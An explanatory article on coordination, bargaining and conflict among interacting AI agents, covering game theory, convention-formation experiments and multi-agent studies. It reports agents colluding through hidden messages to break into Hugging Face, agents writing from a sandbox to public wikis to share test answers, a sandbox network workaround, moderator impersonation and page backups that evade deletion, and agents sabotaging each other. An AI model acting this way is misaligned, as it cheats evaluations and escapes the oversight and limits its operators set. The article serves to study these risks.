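# Coordination, negotiation and conflict among interacting AI agents

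## What coordination, negotiation and conflict mean for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to work over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text, and the tools let it run commands, edit files or send messages. An agent repairing software, for example, reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each step. Companies now run many agents at once, and agents that work for different people encounter one another. They face problems familiar from human groups. Agents coordinate when they fit their separate actions together. They negotiate when their goals partly clash and they look for terms they will all accept. Conflict occurs when that search fails or never starts, and it ranges from a wasteful race for a shared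 resource to sabotage.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by 44 researchers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but admit that the boundary is not always clear. They use "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for. Two agents can run on the same model and serve different principals, and then their goals may differ as much as the principals' interests do.

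### How agents affect one another

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, through messages or a shared environment. Engineers tend to define it more narrowly. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes several instances of a language model that run with separate conversation contexts, with code to coordinate them. A context is the text available to a model while it works. Because the contexts are separate, one agent can learn what another has done only through a channel outside both contexts.

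Agents can influence each other through direct messages and posts on a shared forum, but also through the files they share. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked in parallel on one codebase and produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. When an agent changes a file in a codebase like that, it changes what the others will find there. Biologists call this kind of influence stigmergy, which means coordination through traces.

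Cutting off direct messages between agents does not isolate them from one another, because they can still interact through markets and shared resources. In a simulated market described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), selling agents with no private channel matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Scarce resources create a looser link. Each request that one agent sends to a busy server lengthens the wait for the rest, whether or not any of them knows that the others exist.

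### Orchestrators, subagents and peers

In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, assigns the pieces to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one subagent looks for security holes, others check the tests, style and architecture, and the orchestrator writes a single review. The subagents share information only through the orchestrator. If the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that is relevant to the architecture, the orchestrator has to notice the connection and tell the architecture subagent. Important details are often lost after several such handoffs.

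Peer agents have no fixed authority over one another. They may coordinate through what Anthropic calls shared state, a common database or document that all of them read and write and that nobody manages. Every agent can see a finding immediately, and the others continue if one stops. But two agents may pursue the same lead or work against each other. They can also fall into a loop, replying to each other's notes until the group uses up its budget without making progress. One intermediate design is a message bus, where a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic.

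Working systems mix these designs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Formally, the team was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers, and the helpers expected the lead to assign their work. But the agents also claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, so the helpers, as well as the lead, influenced what other helpers did.

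Anthropic reports that current AI agents work together efficiently as long as each can treat the others as tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They have more trouble working with peers, meaning long-lived agents that have their own goals and no clear order of rank.

A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and can influence one another, with or without a lead agent. Software developers often use the word more narrowly. For example, Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, applies it to teams in which a lead agent delegates to specialised teammates.

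### Three basic situations

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, compactly describes the situations agents face. It assigns each outcome a payoff, a number for how well that outcome serves a party's goal. An AI agent's payoff measures success at its task and doesn't imply that the agent has desires or feelings. In each table below, agent A picks the row, agent B picks the column, and A's payoff comes first.

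A pure coordination game is one in which the parties have the same interest and only need to match. Two cars approach each other on a narrow road:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party could gain by changing its own choice alone. Both cars keeping left is an equilibrium, because a car that switched by itself would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. (In a third equilibrium, each car picks a side by tossing a coin, and they collide half the time.) The payoffs don't favour left over right, so something else has to settle the choice, such as a law, a habit, a message, or what the first driver happened to do. A convention is a shared way of acting that each party follows because the others do.

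Hammond and colleagues simulated a coordination problem of this kind with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Untrained copies failed to coordinate in 2 of 40 simulations, and the specialised ones failed in 31 of 40. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current models. The cause is more lasting, because each copy followed a rule that works wherever everybody follows it. Communication is the natural solution. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can act accordingly because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, nobody has a reason to lie or to deviate.

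In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is worth much less. Suppose two agents share a server, and each can hold back its requests or flood the server with them:

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by flooding and 3 by holding back. If B floods, A gets 1 by flooding and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by flooding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Promising to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to flood and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 if they held back.

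Anthropic observed something similar in a larger group of agents, which had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents began polling the system 30 times a second, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Repetition can change the result, because an agent that will meet the same partner again may lose that partner's future cooperation if it defects now. Similarity between agents may also change it. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does, and should therefore cooperate even in a single round. Their opponents reply that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and that defecting still gives the agent a better result whatever the copy does. The dispute matters in practice when thousands of agents run on one model, but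 similarity alone does not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents could talk, settled on the same strategy, and all defected at the same time.

In a bargaining problem, agents share an interest in reaching an agreement but want different terms. Suppose two agents must divide ten hours of computer time. Each demands 3, 5 or 7 hours without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to ten hours or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

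| | B demands 3 | B demands 5 | B demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A demands 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A demands 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

There are three equilibria in which each agent makes a definite demand: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. Both agents prefer any of these to getting nothing, but they rank the three differently, unlike in the driving table.

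The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is whatever a party gets beyond what it would have had without a deal. Here 5 × 5 = 25 is larger than 3 × 7 = 21, so the hours split evenly. If A could get 2 hours elsewhere without a deal, and any split were possible, the chosen split would maximise (x − 2)(10 − x), where x is A's hours. A would then get 6 hours and B would get 4, so a better fallback gives A a larger share.

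Other principles of fairness give other answers, and Hammond and colleagues note that the idea that one can always identify the "right" equilibrium is contentious. Two agents that each apply a reasonable principle can still make incompatible demands. A common language may be enough for agents to settle which side of the road to use, but it helps less with bargaining, where success also depends on what each agent believes the other will accept.

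### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how far the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together among agents that have the same or nearly the same goal. Agents share a goal in this sense if they win or lose as a team, but not if each is trying to win a prize that only one can have. People rarely share goals this fully, since even teammates care which of them scores. A shared goal is easy to arrange among AI agents, because one principal can give them all the same instruction.

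Conflict arises in mixed-motive situations, where agents' goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a situation that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. The flooded server and the failed bargain both qualify, and neither requires hostility. Agents running on the same model can still come into conflict. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without at first telling any of them about the others, and they were soon sabotaging one another's work. Conflict can also arise when every agent serves its principal faithfully, because the principals may disagree.

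Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it. In the standard case, which is again mixed-motive, sellers who should compete keep prices high together at the buyers' expense. Agents with identical goals can also collude, if their cooperation breaks the terms of their deployment. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, classifies the most prominent incident of 2026 as collusion. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks in a setting that required them to work independently, but they coordinated through hidden messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

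This scheme does not count conflict between agents with wholly opposed goals as a failure of cooperation, because every gain for one is a loss for another and they have no joint benefit to miss. It also excludes breakdowns caused by plain incompetence or an outside attack.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to generally decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse because they stem from the agents' goals, and greater ability can also help agents pursue those goals.

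### What "emergent" means

Writers on multi-agent systems often call a group's behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from interaction and is not present in the designers' specification or in any single agent. A common example is a termite colony, which builds a mound that no termite could build alone. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, add that the environment alone does not fully explain such behaviour either. Work that simply adds up across agents is not emergent, as when a thousand agents each check one file.

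Calling behavior emergent does not imply that a group is conscious or has a mind. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ascribe a goal to a group only where doing so helps to predict what the group will do. A termite colony can therefore have the goal of building a mound even if no individual termite has that goal. In early 2025 they knew of no case of such collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Hugging Face break-in has made the question less hypothetical, though Anderson leaves two interpretations open. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or one could treat the swarm as an agent in its own right that is less well aligned than its members.

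For useful results there is a more exact test. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio that they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the group's performance, and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same total budget. Suppose a group solves 60 problems and a single agent with a smaller budget solves 30. If the single agent also solves 60 when given the group's budget, Γ equals 1 and the larger budget explains the whole difference. Only a value reliably above 1 is evidence that working together improved performance. The ratio can miss some emergent behaviour, since a convention or a feud can arise in a group without raising its score.

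### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the open question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started.

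OpenAI's researchers did part of the coordinating. They assigned some groups to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. After a team of nearly 100 agents settled a related question, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that result to build on. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI reports no trial of a single agent on an equal budget, so the proof shows what a group of this size can do, but Γ can't be determined from it.

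The agents in each group wrote to one another directly. Across the whole Navier–Stokes effort they sent 2.7 million messages, an average of about 8.5 per second over 88 hours, far more than any person could have read as they arrived.

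## How groups of agents settle on shared conventions

Groups of AI agents can settle on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, without a law. They can do this even when no agent knows the size of the group or tries to bring all of it into agreement. They do it mainly by imitation: an agent that sees what a few others have chosen becomes more likely to choose the same, and its choice then influences others. How far agreement spreads depends on how many of the others' choices each agent can see and how strongly it follows them.

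### The naming game

Researchers often study this process with the naming game, which rewards players for using the same word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play it in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. An overlapping team, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, later varied the number of players. In their version, one meeting goes like this:

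1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent learns what the other chose and adds the meeting to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points and do not mention the rest of the population. An agent therefore has a reason to match its current partner, but not to care whether the group agrees.

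The first choices are often close to random. Suppose the list contains "short" and "tall", and by luck agents choose "tall" in seven of the first ten choices. More agents now remember "tall" than "short", so more of them say "tall" at their next meeting, and then even more agents remember it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that whole populations can reach consensus this way, although each agent knows only about its own partners.

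They also found that a population can favour one word even if a single agent, tested alone, picks each word equally often. They call this collective bias. It can happen because the test covers only an agent's first move, when its memory is empty. Later, the agent has to respond to mixed memories, such as three meetings that favoured one word and two that favoured the other. It may then lean slightly one way, and this lean adds up over many meetings.

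A large enough minority of committed agents can overturn an established convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found this when they added agents that always gave the same alternative word, whatever their partners did. If one agent in five is committed, an ordinary agent will on average remember one committed partner among its last five, but about 6% of ordinary agents will by chance remember three or more. Some of these switch to the alternative word, and then the others meet it more often. If there are too few committed agents, the agents that switched return to the old word before the new one can spread.

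### What changes as the group grows

Running thousands of language-model agents through thousands of meetings takes a lot of computation. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, then simulated agents by drawing from those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models. They covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded.

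Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three agents settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached consensus, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. One or two chance matches can decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000 these early chance effects mostly cancel out, and the small bias in how agents respond to mixed memories decides it.

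For a given model and pair of words, every group above a certain size that reached consensus chose the same word. This threshold was 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations remained split between "old" and "young", and between "less" and "more".

Interaction can reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups of up to five did not reverse this, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The models' individual preferences also do not determine which convention a group adopts. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

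Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a mismatch between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences, not a conflict with human values. The game is very simple, all the agents in each population ran on the same model, and newer models may have different thresholds. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that testing one agent, or ten, will reveal what 1,000 would settle on.

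### Following the majority

An agent in the naming game knows only its recent partners, but in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) let each agent see everyone's current choice. (*Science Advances* published a later version in 2026.) They gave every agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and asked it to choose again. Each run lasted an average of ten choices per agent.

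In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the size of the majority. Let m be the group's average opinion, meaning the number of agents for A minus the number for B, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when everyone chooses B, to 1, when everyone chooses A. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

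P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, sets how steep the curve is. Suppose 35 of 50 agents favour A, so m is 0.4. With β = 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses A half the time. With β = 1, it chooses A about 69% of the time, close to A's actual share of 70%. With β = 3, that rises to about 92%.

A group moves towards agreement only if the force β is above 1, meaning that its members exaggerate the majority they see. Suppose 55% of a large group favours A, and each agent chooses once per round based on the previous round. With β = 2, A's expected share rises to 60%, 69%, 82% and 93% over four rounds. With β = 0.5, it falls to 52% and then 51%, and the small majority disappears.

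Complete agreement takes a stronger force β than that, and larger groups need more. Even if everyone else favours A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents will then make about N × e^(−2β) such choices per round, which falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. The force needed is therefore about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

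But the measured force of most models gets weaker in larger groups. The critical group size is where this falling force meets the rising requirement:

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

Below the critical size, a group needs only slightly more time to agree as it grows. Above it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. De Marzo and colleagues illustrated this with 150 Llama agents, splitting them by opinion whenever they failed to agree. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one of the final groups had 25 agents.

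It isn't clear why the force weakens. Models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list, so the cause is probably not that they lose count of opinions in long lists. De Marzo and colleagues connect the effect to the social setting that the prompt describes, but this is only a partial explanation.

They also found that critical size rises steeply with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and they compare the results with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a relationship is a different task from picking A or B, and people in a group of 200 rarely get a list of everyone's opinions before they decide. The trend suggests that newer models could agree in much larger groups, but it is based on a few models that are now old, and the coordination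 time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

Large groups became more uniform in the naming game but less able to agree in the opinion experiment. Two differences between the set-ups probably explain this. A player in the naming game earns points for a match and responds to five meetings, however large the population is. An agent in the opinion experiment earns nothing for agreeing, and the list it sees gets longer with every member. Group size alone therefore does not determine whether agents will form a convention, and what the system shows them matters at least as much.

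### Agents on a public wiki

In those experiments, the researchers decided what the agents would see. In May and June 2026, thousands of agents run by OpenAI developed conventions on a few small German wikis, though nobody had set up the wikis for them or asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies what the agents wrote, using data from four independent researchers who had made the episode public in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki).

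Each agent was taking a timed test. It had to find a number on a public statistics site, wait between ten and ninety minutes, and then answer a variation of the same question, usually for a total of five or six questions. It worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have let it read the internet but not write to it. The agents discovered that the wikis accepted edits through ordinary web requests. An agent on the fourth question could then post the earlier questions and its answers, and an agent still on the second question of the same task could use them to prepare.

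No agent carried any memory from one test to the next. A typical username was active for about two hours, and the system destroyed the sandbox when a test ended. The site's moderator deleted almost all of the pages, but typically not until about fifteen days after an agent had created them. One batch of agents could therefore pass information to the next only through these pages, which makes the episode a clear case of coordination through traces.

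An agent new to the wiki had to decide where to write, what to call itself and how to word its note. De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what was visible to it at each choice, because agents could look only at the page itself and at RecentChanges, a feed of the latest edits across the site. The wiki had no index, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them.

**Where to write.** Of the 1,201 usernames in the main analysis, 403 started by creating a new page and 798 by adding to an existing one. When agents added to a page that was new to them, they chose one from the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. A page that made up a fifth of those lines had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen.

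Pages with many lines in the feed usually have many past writers too, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page with one line. Once a page had a few writers, having more made little difference compared with other pages that had a similar number of lines. The effect of feed lines was enough to concentrate the agents on a few pages, because each edit put a page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent would see it.

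A simple simulation gave a similar result, even though the simulated agents had no information about what any page contained. Each agent created a page 26% of the time, the same rate as in the data, and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten usernames and 0.5% attracted at least forty, compared with 9.7% and 0.7% on the real wiki.

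The agents chose their own usernames, building them from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 are distinct. "Open" appears in 432 names, "Agent" in 295 and "Scout" in 138. If six of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. Names from further back had little influence. The usernames on the page where an agent first wrote predicted its name better than those in the site-wide feed did.

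Popular choices changed as fashions do, with "Watcher" common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model that researchers also use for the turnover of babies' names. In it, each newcomer copies a piece from one of the last thirty names 93% of the time and invents one 7% of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, close to the real 256, but this match is weak evidence because they chose the 7% partly to achieve it. The same setting also reproduces how often the rarer and more common pieces occur, which is stronger evidence.

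De Marzo and colleagues studied how agents worded their notes on the wiki by following 17 pairs of competing forms. A few were names the agents had coined there, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. Others were near-synonyms, such as "deadline" and "horizon", or typing habits, such as writing "1,234" or "1234". In each case, the more often a form appeared on the page, the more likely the next agent was to use it.

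When the page favoured one form and recent edits elsewhere favoured the other, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. Individual pages therefore became fairly consistent, but different pages settled on different forms. Unlike the GPT-4 Turbo agents in the opinion experiment, these agents seldom exaggerated the majority. When a form's visible share rose by ten percentage points, the chance that an agent would use it rose by about nine points for coined forms and about eight for near-synonyms. This roughly proportional copying can preserve a local majority for a long time but does not push a whole site towards one form.

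### The copying rule

De Marzo and colleagues summarise the choice of wording in one formula. For two competing forms, A and B, the probability that the next agent writes A is

P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)s

Here s is the visible share of A. The numbers a and b describe the agents' own habits, where a is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the chance of writing B when only A is visible. If both were zero, P(A) would equal s, so the agents would write A in exact proportion to its visible share.

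Let A be "R4". An agent that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time, so a is 0.05. The two habits add up to 0.09 on average for coined names, which suggests a b of about 0.04. If "R4" makes up 80% of the examples on the page, then

P(A) = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05 − 0.04) × 0.8 = 0.05 + 0.728 = 0.778

The agent writes "R4" about 78% of the time, slightly less often than its share of the page would suggest.

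The two habits add up to 0.23 on average for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typing. They are smallest for coined names, which makes sense. A language model has learned many ways to write a number from its training, but it is unlikely to use a term other agents have just invented unless it has seen that term.

### Why the first writers matter

A small habit gives early writers a lot of influence. If the first ten notes on a fresh page all use "R4" and the next 90 agents follow the rule with a = 0.05 and b = 0.04, the expected share of "R4" after 100 notes is 92%. If the first ten notes all use "#4" instead, it is only 10%. The later agents have the same habits in both cases, so the difference of 82 percentage points comes from an accident at the start.

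By comparison, a typing habit such as writing "CONFIRMED" in capitals has a and b both equal to 0.14, and the same two beginnings lead to expected shares of 76% and 24%. The early notes still matter, but the agents' own habits reduce the difference much faster.

The same mechanism would give more influence to committed writers, who always use the same form. With the values for "R4", the share of "R4" on a page eventually approaches 56% if every agent follows the rule, but only 25% if one note in ten comes from somebody who always writes "#4". For the typing habit, the same change would only lower the share from 50% to 36%.

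The wiki had no older members left to correct newcomers, whereas a human group usually includes people who remember how things were done before and can object to a change. Nearly all the wiki's agents had arrived within the past few hours and knew only what they read on its pages. Agents also tended to write new pages in whatever form the feed was showing, so one edit during a quiet period could influence every agent in the next batch.

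De Marzo and colleagues regard this as their most serious finding. An outsider could influence such a population without access to the models or their instructions, by writing first on a page the agents will read. It would be easiest to plant something new, such as a procedure or a claim about the right answer. The researchers inferred this from how the agents behaved and did not plant a form themselves and watch it spread. The naming-game results with committed agents make the inference more plausible.

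### How much copying explains

Agents on the same page may have written alike without copying each other, because they were often working on the same task. An agent answering a question about OECD data, for example, might put "OECD" in its name whether or not it had seen another agent do so. The coined terms are better evidence of copying, because the task doesn't favour "R4" over "#4" in any obvious way. There is also no log of what each agent read, but De Marzo and colleagues know what was visible when each agent wrote, and show that this predicts what it did.

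A username does not always correspond to one agent either, because some agents changed their names and a few reused common ones. De Marzo and colleagues argue that this would only make copying look weaker than it was.

A more important limit is that copying explains the form of the notes much better than their content, because the agents were also solving problems. On 19 June one agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" to make it last longer. The next day an agent posted a way around the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had used the method successfully. collusion.wiki also describes agents that impersonated the site's moderators and tried to predict future questions by working out how the test generated them. The copying models don't include goals or whether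 a note is useful, so they cannot explain the idea for "ZZZ" or why the agents started helping one another.

The conventions did make that help easier to use. A newcomer could understand notes written in the common vocabulary, and it had a good chance of finding the ones it needed because agents gathered on a few recently edited pages.

### Why the counts differ

Sources give different numbers of edits and agents for the episode, mostly because they count different things. collusion.wiki refers to about 18,000 posts across several sites, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* gives the report's figures for the main site, DSEwiki. De Marzo and colleagues started from the saved versions of pages on four wikis, then removed the accounts of human users and agents that never wrote on a page about a test question.

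| What the figure covers | Edits or posts | Usernames |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on several sites, in collusion.wiki | about 18,000 | |
| Posts on DSEwiki, as SiliconANGLE reports | about 17,000 | more than 3,700 |
| Saved page versions on four wikis | 14,591 | |
| The same without human accounts | 13,661 | 3,099 |
| Agents that wrote on a task page | 5,929 | 1,201 |

The last step removed the most agents. Many of them had a different task, such as the 753 usernames that saved links to a government data set on the evening of 18 June. When De Marzo and colleagues restored all 3,099 names, their conclusions stayed the same.

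The 17,000 posts on DSEwiki still exceed the 13,372 saved versions from the largest wiki in the data. This may be partly because DSEwiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, so short posts could be in one count but not the other. This also makes collusion.wiki's statement that "almost all" of the logs survive more accurate than De Marzo and colleagues' description of a complete record. No version of the username count is an exact count of agents.

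The totals may also rise. Volunteers have used the agents' odd names and repeated phrases to look for similar activity elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group that had found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are small, and much of the material has not been independently confirmed.

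### Moltbook and the problem of hidden human influence

Before the wiki episode, the best-known example of agents apparently forming their own culture was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In early 2026 it drew wide attention for posts in which agents seemed to express self-awareness and demand privacy. According to the news site iAfrica, security researchers later concluded that human intervention probably explained these posts. Moltbook had briefly left its login credentials unsecured, so anyone could pose as an agent.

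The site's agent count was also misleading. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each, and that one person could create many more with a simple loop.

Moltbook's agents may still have real conventions, but a striking post is poor evidence of one unless somebody can establish who wrote it. Statistics from the site also need a way to separate the agents' own behaviour from that of the people operating them. This applies to the measurements Yee and Koh (2026) propose in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, which would use an archive of Moltbook to study how agents specialise, spread information and solve tasks together.

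DSEwiki provides stronger evidence of spontaneous behaviour. SiliconANGLE reports that about 98.5% of the wiki's edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. People also had much less reason to stage agent behaviour there, since the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

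OpenAI had, however, given the agents similar tests with deadlines, which made shared answers valuable, and their training had already given them habits of writing. They developed the practice of helping one another on the wiki, and the names and terms they used to do it, without instructions.

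## How agents work together on shared tasks

Agents work together easily when a task splits into parts that do not affect one another. An agent that does poor work then spoils only its own part. Working together is harder when one agent's output changes another agent's task. If an agent renames a piece of code that four others rely on, those four may not find out until their own code stops running. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on each kind of task, and the results were very different.

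### Searching for software flaws

The task that was easy to divide was a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, because one agent missing a flaw doesn't harm the others' work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, each assigned a particular section of the code.

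With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, so cooperation looks three times as efficient.

Much of the difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the group's finds were outside them. If only the roughly 130 flaws in the core code count, the group's token use rises to about 200,000 per flaw. Anthropic then considers the two methods comparable, and with a single run of each, the remaining gap is weak evidence that either is better. The freedom to look anywhere clearly helped the group, but independent agents could have had the same freedom without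 a forum, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agents gained from communicating.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The group's search found 254 flaws that the independent search missed, and the independent search found nine that the group missed. Anthropic rightly concludes that the methods are largely complementary, though the group's search added far more. The group missed those nine flaws despite using four times as many tokens. It was finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout, so neither method had come close to finding every flaw in the code.

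The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but the comparison within the core code doesn't show that yet.

There is better evidence that sharing information can help agents whose tasks are separate. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test each function at only eight points, then had to predict its output at other points. The instructions mentioned a message board, but did not ask the agents to use it or mention the other agents. By pooling their tests, the five agents could get up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

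Of 13 models, three clearly gained from the message board. Google's Argon 4 improved its score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect and an agent that always answers zero gets 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. Four models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, posted nothing. The number of messages a model posted did not reliably predict how much it gained, since Argon posted fewer than Astra and gained three times as much.

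### Building a game together

Anthropic's harder task was to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared repository, which stores the project's code and tracks every change. In this task, the agents depended on one another's work. For example, a change to how the game stores a player's belongings can break the code for trading and fighting.

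An agent that wants to change the shared code submits its work as a pull request, and the change enters the main version only when somebody merges it. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that agents had merged by the end. A low fraction suggests that changes clashed and the agents abandoned them.

A high fraction could mean that agents cooperated well, or that they never touched the same files, so Anthropic also calculated a code-sharing score. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across its files, in which files count for more if the agent wrote more of them. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of equal length. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is

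0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

An agent scores 0 if it works only in its own files and close to 1 if it makes small contributions to files written mostly by others.

The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked in the same files but could not combine their changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and left most of them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but only because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files, so few changes conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, though its code-sharing score was high only relative to the other models.

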